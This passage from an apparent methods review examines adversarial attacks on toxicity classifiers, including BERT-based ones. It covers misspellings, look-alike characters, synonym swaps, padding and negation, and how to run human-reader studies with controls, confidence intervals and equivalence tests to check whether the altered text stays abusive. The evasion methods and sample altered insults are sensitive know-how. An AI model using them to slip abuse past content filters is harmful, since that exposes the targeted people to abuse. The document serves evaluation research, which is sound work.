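| Type of substitute (average out of 30) | Word embedding | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym, wrong sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
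| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

The embedding offered no antonyms because its makers had adjusted it to push opposites apart, but a swap can still reverse a text's meaning. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a large collection of attack output, includes a film review that says "the acting is amateurish". An attack that uses a word embedding changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic", and the classifier correctly changed its answer from negative to positive. A check for antonyms would have allowed the swap because the two words aren't dictionary opposites. Across the collection, readers still found about 81% of the altered abusive texts toxic.

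These counts suggest a bigger problem for meaning than for toxicity. Chiang and Lee use WordNet as the standard and didn't have anyone rate the large "none of these" group. A word can be missing from WordNet's list and still work as an insult, as "crooks" does in place of "idiots". The second table also counts candidates, many of which an attack's constraints may reject, although similarity thresholds don't reliably separate good substitutes from bad ones. Other forms of the same word, which Chiang and Lee count as mostly ungrammatical, are among the replacements most likely to preserve an insult. "You are an idiotic" is ungrammatical but still insulting.

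A true synonym can also lose the insult, because dictionaries group words mainly by what they refer to and much less by the attitude they convey. "Shut your gob" and "shut your mouth" give the same order, but the first is ruder. Correcting the word sense, as Chiang and Lee recommend, would prevent errors like "you are a jolt" but not this loss of rudeness.

### Added text

Kurita and colleagues pad a comment by repeating harmless phrases from it at the end, so that one complaint about a game guide finishes with "is on it is on it". A reader has no reason to let the padding offset the insult, so the comment looks strange but is as abusive as before. When padding was combined with misspellings, a BERT-based classifier caught 60% of toxic Wikipedia comments, down from 91%.

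Padding can soften a comment when the reader connects the added words to the insult. Adding the single word "love" is an effective way to lower toxicity scores, but it changes little for the reader when it comes at the end of a paragraph of abuse. In a short message, "you idiot, love" could pass for teasing between friends, and "love you, idiot" almost certainly would. The reading depends on where the word goes and who is speaking to whom, and a rater who sees an isolated comment doesn't know who is speaking to whom.

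Negation is different because it usually reverses the insult. Hosseini and colleagues put "not" in front of abusive words in their early tests of Perspective, and the scores stayed high. *Not-in-Perspective* builds on this result with the example "you are not an idiot", in which the insulting phrase scores 0.932. Readers would call the sentence harmless, so the classifier's mistake is a false alarm. In the notation used earlier, F(x′) ≠ b and H(x′) = b, whereas a valid example needs the reverse.

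If a study includes negation among its evasion attacks, a classifier that understood "not" would correctly label "you are not an idiot" as non-toxic. The study would count that as a successful attack, so the better classifier would appear more vulnerable.

"Not" doesn't always cancel an insult, so readers have to judge the whole sentence. *Not-in-Perspective* proposes a correction that subtracts the score of a negated toxic phrase from 1, so 0.932 becomes 0.068. This works for a plain denial but would fail on "you are not just an idiot", where the writer is about to add something worse, and on "I'm not saying you're an idiot", which most people would take as an insult.

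### Questions that expose each failure

A reader who hasn't seen the seed text can usually reveal these failures by answering one question about the altered version.

| Edit | Typical failure | Question for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled letters | The reader can't work out a long or badly scrambled word | What word did the writer intend? |
| Misspelling that forms another word | The reader accepts the accidental word | Has the writer misspelled anything, and what should it say? |
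| Look-alike characters | Too little of the key word is left, or one letter has become another | What does the altered word say in this sentence? |
| Changed layout | A space or line break moves a word boundary | How would you type this sentence normally? |
| Replacement with an unrelated or wrong-sense word | The insult disappears or the sentence becomes nonsense | Does this insult anyone, and which words do it? |
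| Replacement with a milder synonym | The criticism remains but the contempt has gone | Is this toxic, under the classifier's definition? |
| Padding | The added words make the insult sound like a joke or affection | Is the writer being hostile or friendly? |
| Negation | The writer now denies the insult | Is the writer calling someone this, or saying that they aren't? |

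## Designing a test with human readers

In a test with human readers, the choices of texts, questions, readers and calculation method can each change the toxicity preservation rate, which is the share of altered texts that readers still judge toxic.

### Sampling from the successes

The texts shown to readers should be a random sample of the attack's successes, because an attack success rate counts only those. Kurita and colleagues instead altered 200 Wikipedia comments, half of them toxic, and showed them to readers whether or not a classifier still flagged them. Their BERT-based classifier still flagged most of the toxic comments after such edits, so many of the texts probably did not evade it. If heavily damaged words fool a classifier more often, those texts were also easier to read than the successes.

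Hand-picked examples mislead because researchers tend to choose ones that read well, and nobody else can see how many they left out. Choosing examples at random helps less if the researchers also judge them. Kurita and colleagues print randomly chosen evasions and judge that the toxicity survives, but they knew what each text had said before it was edited.

In a study of several attacks, a simple random sample will consist mostly of output from whichever attack succeeds most often. When Asthana and colleagues attacked abusive tweets, TextFooler produced about 5,000 successes and a genetic-algorithm attack about 800. For their reader test, they randomly sampled at most 30 texts from each combination of attack, classifier and data source. This stratified sampling leaves enough texts from each attack to compare the attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues also stratified by the share of words changed,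 in steps of five percentage points.

Researchers who sample equally from groups of different sizes have to weight each group's result by the group's size before averaging. Suppose readers find 90% of one attack's 900 successes toxic and 60% of another attack's 100. The plain average is 75%, but 87% of all the successes are toxic. The correction is sometimes tiny, as with the attacks on the abusive tweets, where weighting by number of successes moves the preservation rate from 80.7% to about 81%.

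Asthana and colleagues found that all twelve of their attacks often succeeded on the same news comment. Twelve versions of one insult are less informative than twelve different insults, so it is best to sample one version of each seed text.

### Control texts

Control texts are unaltered texts that readers judge alongside the altered ones, without knowing which are which. They are necessary because readers dispute some labels even of unaltered texts. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers agreed with the original label of 88.78% of unaltered film and service reviews and 71.86% of altered ones. The difference suggests that the edits changed how readers labelled roughly 17% of the texts, rather than the 28% that the altered reviews alone would suggest.

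Readers found about 81% of Asthana and colleagues' altered abusive texts toxic. Some of the remaining 19% may not have seemed toxic to these readers even before the alterations, but Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of the unaltered comments.

The best toxic controls are the seed texts of the sampled successful attacks, shown to different readers. A random set of toxic comments is a worse match because the classifier flagged every seed text in the sample but missed its perturbed version. Kurita and colleagues matched their texts this way and made sure no reader saw both versions of a comment.

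A study of abuse has to warn its participants, and people who expect abuse may see it in harmless text. Benign controls can check for this. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) used them in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, a study of an attack that uses visual formatting to hide harmful phrases in harmless text. They ran two extra surveys with the usual warning and only benign texts. Readers reported harm in 2.74% of 2,440 judgments when they saw texts singly, and in 3.40% of 2,500 when they saw them in pairs.

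The warning therefore caused few false alarms. But the benign material in this study came from reviews with the highest possible rating, which are very different from abuse. Angry but acceptable comments from the same forum as the seed texts would be a harder test. Altering some benign comments would also show whether readers take strange spelling as a sign that the writer is hiding something nasty. If they do, the preservation rate will be too high.

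Morris and colleagues suggest checking readers' attention by mixing in easy items with known answers and rejecting the work of people who do badly on them. Those items should have nothing to do with toxicity, because removing readers who dispute a toxicity label would create the agreement that the controls are supposed to measure.

### Presentation

Readers should judge toxicity from the altered text alone, since that is all the target of the abuse would see. To judge whether the meaning is preserved, they need both versions. A study that measures both should therefore show the paired texts last, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did. Their participants each judged five altered and five unrelated original texts one at a time, and saw altered texts beside their originals only in the final part.

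The order matters because a garbled word is much easier to read once you know what it says. Psychologists have found the same effect with pictures and call it visual hindsight bias. *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception* reports that people who know what to expect in a picture have a different threshold for detecting it. Telling readers to disregard the original is unlikely to help, since *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* reports that hindsight bias in general persists even when people are explicitly told to ignore what they know. Neither paper is about misspelled insults, but readers probably show the same bias with "mroon" as with a blurred photograph.

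A wrong early guess can also make later recognition harder. The work on pictures describes an older experiment in which people who first saw a very blurred image were worse at recognizing it as it became clearer, apparently because they held on to their first idea. A reader who sees a badly scrambled version of a comment and then a milder one may likewise hold on to a wrong guess. Showing each reader only one version of a text avoids both problems.

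In Yang and colleagues' first round, readers compared two passages that hid the same harmful content and chose the one in which it was easier to recognize. This was open to the hindsight problem, because anyone who worked out one passage knew what to look for in the other. The design is reasonable for ranking disguises, but it can't show how often a reader would notice the content unaided. In the second round, which measured recognition, readers saw one text at a time.

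Researchers also have to decide how much of the conversation to show. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected ratings of posts about eight social groups, first alone and then with invented comments before and after them. With the added context, raters labelled more posts about Muslims, Black people and women as toxic, while labels for posts about the other five groups tended to change to non-toxic. Altered texts and their controls should therefore have the same context, or none.

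### Wording the questions

| Question | What the answer measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this toxic?" | The label that the classifier should have given | Misses an insult that has become milder but is still toxic |
| "How toxic is this, from 1 to 5?" | The degree of toxicity | Needs a cut-off to produce a label |
| "How similar are these texts?" | Shared words as well as shared meaning | Rates near-identical sentences as similar even if their meanings differ |
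| "Do the changes preserve the meaning?" | Meaning preservation | Doesn't show whether the text is toxic |

A yes-or-no question most closely matches what a classifier does. A graded scale gives more detail, and researchers can still convert the ratings into a label. Asthana and colleagues had five workers rate each text from 1 to 5 and counted it as toxic if the median was above 3. The rule for turning ratings into a label can change the result. Ratings of 5, 5, 3, 3 and 3 have a mean of 3.8 but a median of 3, so with the same cut-off the text would be toxic by the mean but not by the median. Researchers should choose the rule before they see any ratings.

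Small changes in a question's wording can also change whose reaction readers report. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted, so readers had to imagine that group's reaction, whereas readers asked "Is this toxic?" can give their own.

Amazon Mechanical Turk has a ready-made form for the similarity question, on which workers rate two sentences from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues advise against this question, arguing that the form inflates the scores of word-replacement attacks because they leave most of the words in place. "You are an idiot" and "you are no idiot" differ by only one word but have opposite meanings. Morris and colleagues instead gave workers the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" and highlighted the characters that differed.

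The paper gives no figures comparing the two wordings on the same texts, so the size of the effect is unknown. The argument is still convincing, because readers asked about similarity aren't told what kind of similarity counts.

### Asking readers to type what they understood

Readers cannot reliably judge how much they have understood. In Yang and colleagues' second round, people said whether they recognized all, some or none of the harmful content, and those who recognized any then typed the words they had seen. The two answers often did not match. Some people typed the whole hidden sentence after choosing "some". Others chose "all" but typed only one or two of the most striking words. A few typed only words from the survey question.

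A typed answer is stronger evidence because someone else can check it. Yang and colleagues used software to compare each answer with the hidden sentence, then reviewed the answers by hand and corrected the recognition level. For a misspelled insult, the check can be limited to whether the reader recovered the abusive word. Similarity software is unreliable for this because it would rate "You are so dub" as almost identical to "you are so dumb", even though a reader who types the former has missed the insult.

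The typing should come after the toxicity question. Someone who has to write out a sentence will study it more closely than someone reading comments, and may find an insult they would otherwise have missed. Typing also takes time. Yang and colleagues expected their survey of 21 such texts to take between 17 and 25 minutes, so researchers might ask for typed answers on only some of the texts.

Typing can't replace the toxicity question. A reader may copy out "underqualified people" perfectly and still be right to call the sentence harmless.

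### Readers who disagree

Suvarna and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. They describe this agreement as moderate and comparable to that in earlier work on toxic language. Researchers should therefore expect substantial disagreement about altered text even if every reader can decipher it.

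Some of the disagreement depends on whether the reader belongs to the group a post targets. Three members of the targeted group and three other people rated each post, and the two sets of raters disagreed on the label for 27.5% of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people.

Chance probably explains part of that 27.5%, because each panel had only three raters. If 80% of people in both groups found a post toxic, two panels of three would still reach different majority verdicts about 19% of the time. But Suvarna and colleagues also tested the ratings themselves and found statistically significant differences between members and outsiders, although these were weak for posts about Latino and Mexican people.

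*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) is about reclaimed language, meaning slurs that members of a targeted group use among themselves. It argues that comparing members with outsiders misses the range of views within the group.

Ordinary users of the platform are suitable readers for a general insult such as "idiot". If the seed texts attack a particular group, the panel should include members of that group, who may recognize a disguised slur that an outsider has never seen. The study should report their ratings separately.

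Most research on hate speech doesn't allow such a breakdown. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report nothing about who the annotators were. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists several exceptions. Some record age, gender and ethnicity, and one also records racial attitudes and beliefs about free speech.

Readers' language background also matters, though perhaps less than expected. Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 136 native or bilingual speakers of English, 183 people with professional proficiency and 59 with limited working proficiency. Proficiency made no difference to whether readers gave altered reviews the original label. However, the replacement words were correctly spelled, and the general opinion in a review is often clear. Misspelled slang is likely to be harder for people who learned English at school.

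### Numbers of readers and rules for combining them

Kurita and colleagues collected two ratings for each version of a comment, Asthana and colleagues five, and Morris and colleagues ten. An odd number of ratings avoids ties on a yes-or-no question. The rule for combining the ratings can matter more than how many there are, as this calculation for two hypothetical texts shows.

| Rule for calling a text toxic | Chance if 80% of all readers find it toxic | Chance if 60% do |
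|---|---|---|
| One reader says so | 80% | 60% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 65% |
| At least three of five | 94% | 68% |
| All five | 33% | 8% |

The same text, rated by readers from the same population, has a 94% chance of counting as toxic under one rule for combining ratings and a 33% chance under another, so preservation rates from studies with different rules are not comparable. The median rule that Asthana and colleagues used is equivalent to a majority rule, because the median of five ratings is above 3 exactly when at least three of the ratings are above 3.

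The rule for turning readers' ratings into a label should match the one used to label the seed texts. Suppose the seed comments were labeled toxic when at least half their raters called them toxic, but a study counts an altered version as toxic only if all five of its readers do. Most borderline comments would appear to lose their toxicity even if the attack had changed nothing. Unaltered controls would reveal the problem because they would also fail the stricter rule.

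*Web(er) of Hate* counts 48 datasets that resolve annotator disagreements by simple majority, 27 that use extra annotators, 8 that use meetings and 9 that discard disputed items. Discarding is a bad choice for this test, because an edit that turns a clear insult into an ambiguous remark will produce such disagreements. According to the survey, a single label is acceptable when annotators are applying a common rulebook, but counterproductive when the aim is to record a range of opinion.

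A majority label is still useful for deciding whether the classifier made an error. Publishing the vote counts too lets others apply a different rule and see when a text has dropped from five votes out of five to three, which doesn't change the majority label.

A proper panel isn't expensive. Asthana and colleagues gathered about 29,700 ratings for roughly $3,200, at a rate meant to pay at least $15 an hour. At that price, having five readers rate each of 100 altered texts, their 100 seed texts and 50 benign controls would cost about $135. Typed answers would cost more, but a panel would usually still be within the budget of a researcher who can afford to run an attack.

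### Consent and exposure to abuse

Readers in these studies are paid to read abuse, so they need to know that before they start. Yang and colleagues had their institution's ethics board review the study and admitted only adults. They obtained informed consent, showed a content warning, let participants withdraw at any time and collected no personally identifying information. The warning does prime readers, and the remedy is to keep it and include benign controls.

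Short sessions limit readers' exposure to toxic text and improve the data. Each of Kurita and colleagues' ten participants rated 80 comments. By the end of such a session, readers may have learned how the disguises work and be able to decipher words they couldn't have read at the start. Spreading the texts over more people and randomizing their order reduce this effect.

Members of a targeted group are the readers most likely to be hurt by abuse aimed at that group. Researchers who recruit them should tell them beforehand what kind of abuse to expect and let them skip any text without losing pay. A skipped text should be recorded as missing, because counting it as non-toxic would misclassify the most upsetting texts. Readers who have to type out what they saw can replace part of a slur with asterisks.

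### How precise is the rate?

Suppose readers judge 80 of 100 randomly sampled successes toxic. The preservation rate is 80%, but another sample of 100 would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which Yang and colleagues used for their selection rates, works well for percentages. With p for the observed share, n for the number of texts and z = 1.96, its limits are

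[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If readers still judge 80 of 100 perturbed texts toxic, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 71% to 87%. The result is therefore consistent with an attack that removes the toxicity from about 13% of texts, or from as many as 29%.

| Texts judged toxic | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
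| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many texts. Here n counts texts, not ratings, so if five readers each rate the same 100 texts, n is still 100. Adding readers makes each label more reliable, but seeing more of what the attack produces requires more texts. The interval accounts only for chance in which texts were sampled, so it doesn't correct for readers' mistakes or a badly worded question.

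### Showing that toxicity is unchanged

Researchers often want to claim that an attack leaves toxicity intact. Kurita and colleagues compared the ratings of original and altered comments with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether either version tends to score higher. They found no significant difference at the 1% level and concluded that their edits were unlikely to remove toxicity.

A non-significant difference in toxicity does not show that toxicity is unchanged. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that a non-significant result means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect. The study may have been too small to detect a real effect. If non-significance counted as proof of unchanged toxicity, studies with fewer readers would be more likely to provide it. Using a significance threshold of 1% instead of the usual 5% makes this problem worse,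 because a difference then has to be larger to count.

Kurita and colleagues' results are consistent with a sizeable loss of toxicity. Readers rated the altered version less toxic than the original for 14% of the comments. Half of the comments were non-toxic originally and had little toxicity to lose. If all the drops were in the toxic half, they affected 28% of it. Some of the drops must be noise, since each version got only two ratings, but the test can't rule out that others are real.

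The same thing can happen in a larger study. Suppose readers judge 88 of 100 unaltered toxic controls toxic, and 80 of 100 altered texts. A standard test for two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is not significant, even though the best estimate is that the edits reduced the share of texts judged toxic by eight percentage points.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that perturbation causes a meaningful loss of toxicity. The researcher first decides how large a loss would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a loss that large. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the entire population. A study based on a sample can therefore show only that any difference is too small to matter.

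Lakens describes the most common equivalence test, called two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis of the first test is that toxicity falls by at least the margin, and that of the second is that it rises by at least as much. If a researcher rejects both at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margins. A researcher who cares only about lost toxicity can run only the first test.

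Let d be the altered texts' rate minus the controls' rate, SE its standard error and M the margin. The test rules out a loss of M or more if

(d + M) / SE > 1.645.

In the example, d is −0.08 and SE is about 0.052. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the test statistic is 0.39, which is far too low. The 90% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 16.5 points to a gain of 0.5. The study was too small to show either that the edits reduce toxicity or that they preserve it.

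Suppose each group has 400 texts, and readers judge 88% of the controls and 86% of the altered texts toxic. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 5.9 points to a gain of 1.9, so the researcher can say that any loss is smaller than 10 points.

The researcher has to fix the margin before collecting the data. Otherwise, a researcher who finds that the loss could be as large as 16.5 points can then set the margin at 17. Medicine sometimes has a natural margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients say they feel slightly better after a change of 9 millimetres. Toxicity research has no such convention, so the margin has to come from the claim being tested. If a paper reports that one attack beats another by 15 points, a loss of 5 points wouldn't overturn the ranking, but a loss of 20 could.

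Where no such reasoning is available, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has the resources to detect. This is a poor choice for toxicity because it gives small studies wide margins. By his calculation, 100 observations per group allow a margin of 0.414 standard deviations. With a baseline of 88%, that is about 13 percentage points, so an attack could remove the abuse from one text in eight and still pass the test.

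Researchers can avoid this by calculating the sample size from the margin. Suppose 88% of unaltered texts count as toxic, the edits don't change that share, and the researchers want an 80% chance of passing the one-sided test. A margin of 10 points then requires about 130 texts in each group, and a margin of 5 points about 520. If the edits lower the share by 5 points, showing that the loss is below 10 points requires about 610 texts in each group. These figures treat the two groups as unrelated. Using the seed texts as controls usually reduces the number needed, if the analysis compares each altered text with its own original.

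A study needs an equivalence test only to determine whether an edit changed readers' judgments by more than a stated amount. To estimate how many of an attack's successes are real, researchers need the preservation rate and its interval, even if the rate is well below that of the controls.

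## What readers said in published studies

Few research teams have shown altered abuse to readers and published the results. Apart from Zhu and colleagues, who used human ratings mainly to train and check automatic filters, three teams asked how toxic the text was or whether it was toxic at all. Others asked which of two versions kept the meaning better, whether a misspelling could stand in for the correct word, or whether readers could find an insult hidden in a harmless passage. Altered text can score high on any of the last three questions and still have a much lower toxicity preservation rate.

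### Altered and unaltered text in the same study

*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack of the same name that tries five edits on each of the words that matter most to the classifier: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a look-alike character or one from a neighbouring key, and replacing the whole word with a similar one. "Foolish" could become "folish", "fo0lish" or "silly". The attack keeps whichever edit lowers the classifier's confidence most.

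The researchers then hired 297 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia comments as toxic or non-toxic. They used 500 unaltered texts and 500 altered ones that had fooled a classifier. Three workers labelled each text, and no worker labelled more than 20.

The workers gave the original label to 95.5% of the unaltered texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. The 90% confidence interval for that difference runs from a drop of about 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.6, so for reviews and comments together, the edits probably lowered that rate by less than three points. Most of the errors on both altered and unaltered texts were on a few ambiguous ones.

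The toxicity result is harder to extract because Li and colleagues report a single pair of percentages for both tasks, but those percentages still give a lower limit. Workers changed the label of about 25 of the 500 altered texts. If 250 of the 500 were toxic comments, and all 25 changes were among them, 90% of the toxic comments stayed toxic to readers. The rate was higher if some of the changes were among the reviews. But the test data contained as many harmless comments as toxic ones. If the attack also made harmless comments look toxic to the classifier, perhaps only 125 of the altered texts started out toxic, and the lower limit falls to 80%.

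The paper is also ambiguous about which texts readers judged. It describes "500 legitimate samples and 500 adversarial samples from IMDB and Kaggle datasets, respectively". The reviews came from IMDB and the comments from Kaggle, so read literally, this means all the unaltered texts were reviews and all the altered ones were comments. In that case, the 94.9% applies only to comments, and the 95.5% can't serve as a control for it, because judging a film review is a different task. Either way, readers seem to have found at least 80% of the altered toxic comments toxic, and probably a good deal more.

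The workers also had to mark any suspicious words. They found 30.1% of the attack's edits, compared with 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. A reader who overlooks a misspelling has presumably seen the intended word, which is usually a good sign that the meaning was preserved. Workers found whole-word replacements least often, but overlooking one of these shows only that the new word fits the sentence.

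Kurita and colleagues asked only about toxicity, but on a much smaller scale, with 800 ratings of 200 comments. They found no significant difference at the 1% level. Their data rule out some possibilities, but don't show that the edits had no effect on perceived toxicity.

Readers rated the unaltered version as more toxic for 28 of the 200 comments (14%). Even if all 28 were among the 100 comments that started out toxic, the 95% confidence interval for the share of toxic comments that became less toxic would run from about 20% to 38%. So these edits are unlikely to make most toxic comments less toxic, and those that do become less toxic may still be toxic.

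A moderate loss of toxicity could have gone undetected. Suppose readers rated the altered version as less toxic for 28 of the 100 toxic comments and more toxic for 14. A sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is not significant at the 1% level. The edits could therefore have produced a net loss in 14 comments, and the researchers would still have reported no significant difference. Their Wilcoxon test also uses the size of each difference, so its exact limit would be somewhat different.

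The attack also left some insults unchanged. It alters only words on an automatically compiled list of 50,000, and Kurita and colleagues found that the list lacked some obviously toxic words. A comment containing one of the missing words keeps a legible insult, so readers will still call it toxic, but a classifier is also more likely to catch it. The sample wasn't limited to comments that evaded a classifier, so such comments could have made the edits seem to preserve toxicity better than they do.

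### Why abuse seemed to survive better than opinion

Asthana and colleagues collected far more ratings by having five Mechanical Turk workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts, all of which had fooled a classifier. The texts came from six data sets, three containing abuse and three containing opinions about films or climate change.

| Data set | Average length in words | Original label survived |
|---|---|---|
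| Abusive tweets (Hatebase) | 14 | 80.7% |
| News comments (Civil Comments) | 51 | 81.3% |
| Wikipedia comments | 68 | 81.2% |
| Climate change tweets | 17 | 48.3% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 19 | 50.7% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 52.4% |

The 30-point gap between abuse and opinion may arise because abusive comments usually contain several cues, so an attack can spoil one and leave the rest. Some of the printed examples fit this explanation. One Wikipedia comment calls its target a moron, then mentions "fools" and people with no brains. Five of the six altered versions in the paper leave those later insults intact. Changing "moron" to "moon" was enough to get the comment past the classifier, but hardly anyone would read the result as friendly.

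Longer texts kept their labels little or no more often than shorter ones. Longer texts have room for more cues, so spare cues are probably not the main reason labels survive. Abusive tweets averaging 14 words kept their labels as often as Wikipedia comments averaging 68. Full film reviews kept theirs barely more often than single sentences, though a 231-word review probably repeats its verdict several times.

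This test is rough because length is only a proxy for the number of cues, and the averages describe whole data sets rather than the texts that readers saw. An attack may also have to change more words in a long text before the classifier misclassifies it, removing the extra cues. Still, extra cues seem unlikely to explain why tweets, which averaged 14 words, kept their labels so much more often than reviews, which averaged 231.

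Another possibility is that opinions are easier to reverse than abuse. One attack changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied" in a lukewarm review, which then ended on a favourable note. Abuse has no such obvious opposite, and swapping an insult for a random noun often produces an odd sentence that still sounds hostile. This seems plausible to me for single words, but nobody has tested it on these texts.

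The design of the study may also account for part of the gap. Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments in the abuse data, so a worker who chose 4 or 5 on the five-point scale every time would have "preserved" every label. The same worker would have preserved only about half the labels on the film reviews, which included both positive and negative ones. A general tendency to give high ratings would therefore produce a high figure for abuse and one near 50% for film reviews, which is roughly what the researchers found.

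Some evidence suggests that the opinion figures are too low. DeepWordBug only misspells words, and a reader who can decipher a misspelled "dissatisfied" has no reason to think that the reviewer liked the film. Yet only 58% of the film-review sentences that DeepWordBug altered kept their original label. For full IMDB reviews altered by TextBugger, the figure was 46% or 56%, depending on which software ran the attack. But if half of the altered texts in Li and colleagues' study were reviews, the study's workers gave the original label to at least 90% of the reviews that TextBugger altered.

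The rating scale could explain some of this disagreement. Asthana and colleagues counted a film review with a median rating of 3 as having lost its label, whereas Li and colleagues had workers choose between positive and negative. A lukewarm review would often fail the stricter test even unaltered. The attack's settings may also have differed. Still, the disagreement is large enough to make the 30-point gap weak evidence that editing preserves abuse better than opinion.

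The researchers collected no ratings of unaltered texts, though such ratings would have settled much of this. They planned to sample 30 texts from each of five data sets and 15 from the much longer IMDB reviews, or 165 texts for each pairing of an attack with a classifier. With twelve attacks, three classifiers and five workers per text, that makes 165 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 29,700 ratings of altered texts, which is the total number of ratings they report.

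The 81% for abuse therefore estimates how often these workers considered the text toxic after a successful attack. It doesn't measure how much toxicity the edits removed, and it would be inflated if the workers tended to give high ratings.

### Differences between attacks

Asthana and colleagues also break down the results by attack. TextBugger appears twice because they ran it from both TextAttack and OpenAttack, a similar library.

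| Attack | Type of edit | Hatebase | Wikipedia | Civil Comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 87% | 84% | 84% | 85% |
| TextBugger (TextAttack) | Characters | 79% | 89% | 85% | 84% |
| IGA | Words | 84% | – | 83% | 84% |
| Genetic (Alzantot) | Words | 84% | 81% | 84% | 83% |
| VIPER | Characters | 82% | 87% | 80% | 83% |
| TextBugger (OpenAttack) | Both | 77% | 88% | 83% | 83% |
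| HotFlip | Characters | 77% | 83% | 81% | 80% |
| Pruthi | Characters | 84% | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| TextFooler | Words | 82% | 74% | 80% | 79% |
| FasterGenetic | Words | 74% | 79% | 82% | 78% |
| PSO | Words | 81% | 73% | 78% | 77% |
| BAE | Words | 78% | 79% | 74% | 77% |

DeepWordBug has higher percentages than BAE, at 84% to 87% against 74% to 79%, but the samples are too small to conclude that it preserves toxicity better. Each percentage for a single data set comes from at most 90 texts, and 80% of 90 texts has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. Nearly every figure in the table lies within that range.

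The ratings are consistent with all twelve attacks preserving toxicity equally often. Pooling the three data sets gives about 270 texts per attack, and a chi-squared test across the attacks gives a value of about 15, below the 19.7 needed for significance at the 5% level. This test treats the texts as independent, although several attacks often succeeded on the same comment. Comparing DeepWordBug with BAE alone gives a p-value of about 0.02, but these are the best and worst of the twelve attacks, and a few gaps of this size should turn up by chance among the 66 possible pairs.

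Grouping the attacks by type of edit gives a slightly clearer pattern. Character edits averaged about 83% and word replacements about 80%. Most of that difference comes from the Wikipedia comments, where the averages were 84% and 77%. On the other two data sets, the two averages differed by less than two percentage points.

The gap is smaller than one might expect, since readers can usually decipher a misspelled insult but can't recover one that an ordinary word has replaced. Perhaps the replacement is often another insult, as when TextFooler changed "moron" to "cretin". The rest of the comment may also be abusive enough that losing one word makes little difference. Or the workers may not have read closely enough to notice the change. Unaltered and benign controls would help to distinguish that last explanation from the others.

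The two versions of TextBugger differ by no more than two points on each of the abuse data sets. This close match may be partly luck rather than a sign of consistent ratings, because the same versions differ by 10 points on full film reviews and 17 on film-review sentences. But their 88% and 89% on Wikipedia comments fit the range implied by Li and colleagues' study of the same attack on the same kind of comment.

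### Questions about meaning, spelling and readability

Le and colleagues compared ANTHRO, their attack based on people's real misspellings, with TextBugger. They showed readers toxic comments on which both attacks had succeeded, each alongside its two altered versions. Readers chose the version that better preserved the original's meaning, or said they couldn't decide.

Mechanical Turk workers preferred ANTHRO's version 82% of the time, and professional annotators with experience of toxic text preferred it 75%. The reported statistics imply only about 49 judgments from the workers and 45 from the professionals, so the interval around the 82% is wide, at roughly 69% to 90%, but entirely above 50%.

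A preference for one attack doesn't show how often either preserves toxicity. In an example from a companion question about which version looks more human, the original sentence is "He is a CHEATER, and the article should say that." One version has "CHETAER" and the other "CHETER". A reader could prefer either and still recognize the accusation in both. ANTHRO could win 82% of the comparisons whether both attacks nearly always kept the insult or usually destroyed it.

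Le and colleagues summarise this result by saying that ANTHRO outperforms TextBugger by over 50% in semantic preservation. They are comparing ANTHRO's 75% share of readers' preferences with the 50% share that each attack would get if readers had no favourite. The figure doesn't mean that ANTHRO preserved the meaning of 50% more texts.

They also built a combined attack that can choose from both sets of misspellings. On toxic comments, it fooled a BERT classifier 82% of the time, up from 72% for ANTHRO alone, but readers preferred its output to TextBugger's only 64% to 68% of the time. Nobody compared the combined attack directly with ANTHRO, but it seems to have gained some of its additional success by preserving less of the meaning, as one would expect from an attack that chooses edits by their effect on the classifier.

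In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) used ANTHRO's method to build a test set for toxicity classifiers. They took toxic comments from the Civil Comments archive, found the word that mattered most to a classifier, and replaced it with a misspelling from social media. Five workers compared each altered sentence with the original and rated from 1 to 5 how likely the misspelling could substitute for the correct word. The instructions explained substitution as evading hate speech detection with a similar meaning or sound.

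Ye and colleagues started with 2,120 sentences. Workers had to click on the misspelled word in a sentence before rating it. Removing the tasks where workers failed to find the word left 1,707 sentences, and the researchers kept 1,339 of these (78.4%) as high-quality misspellings.

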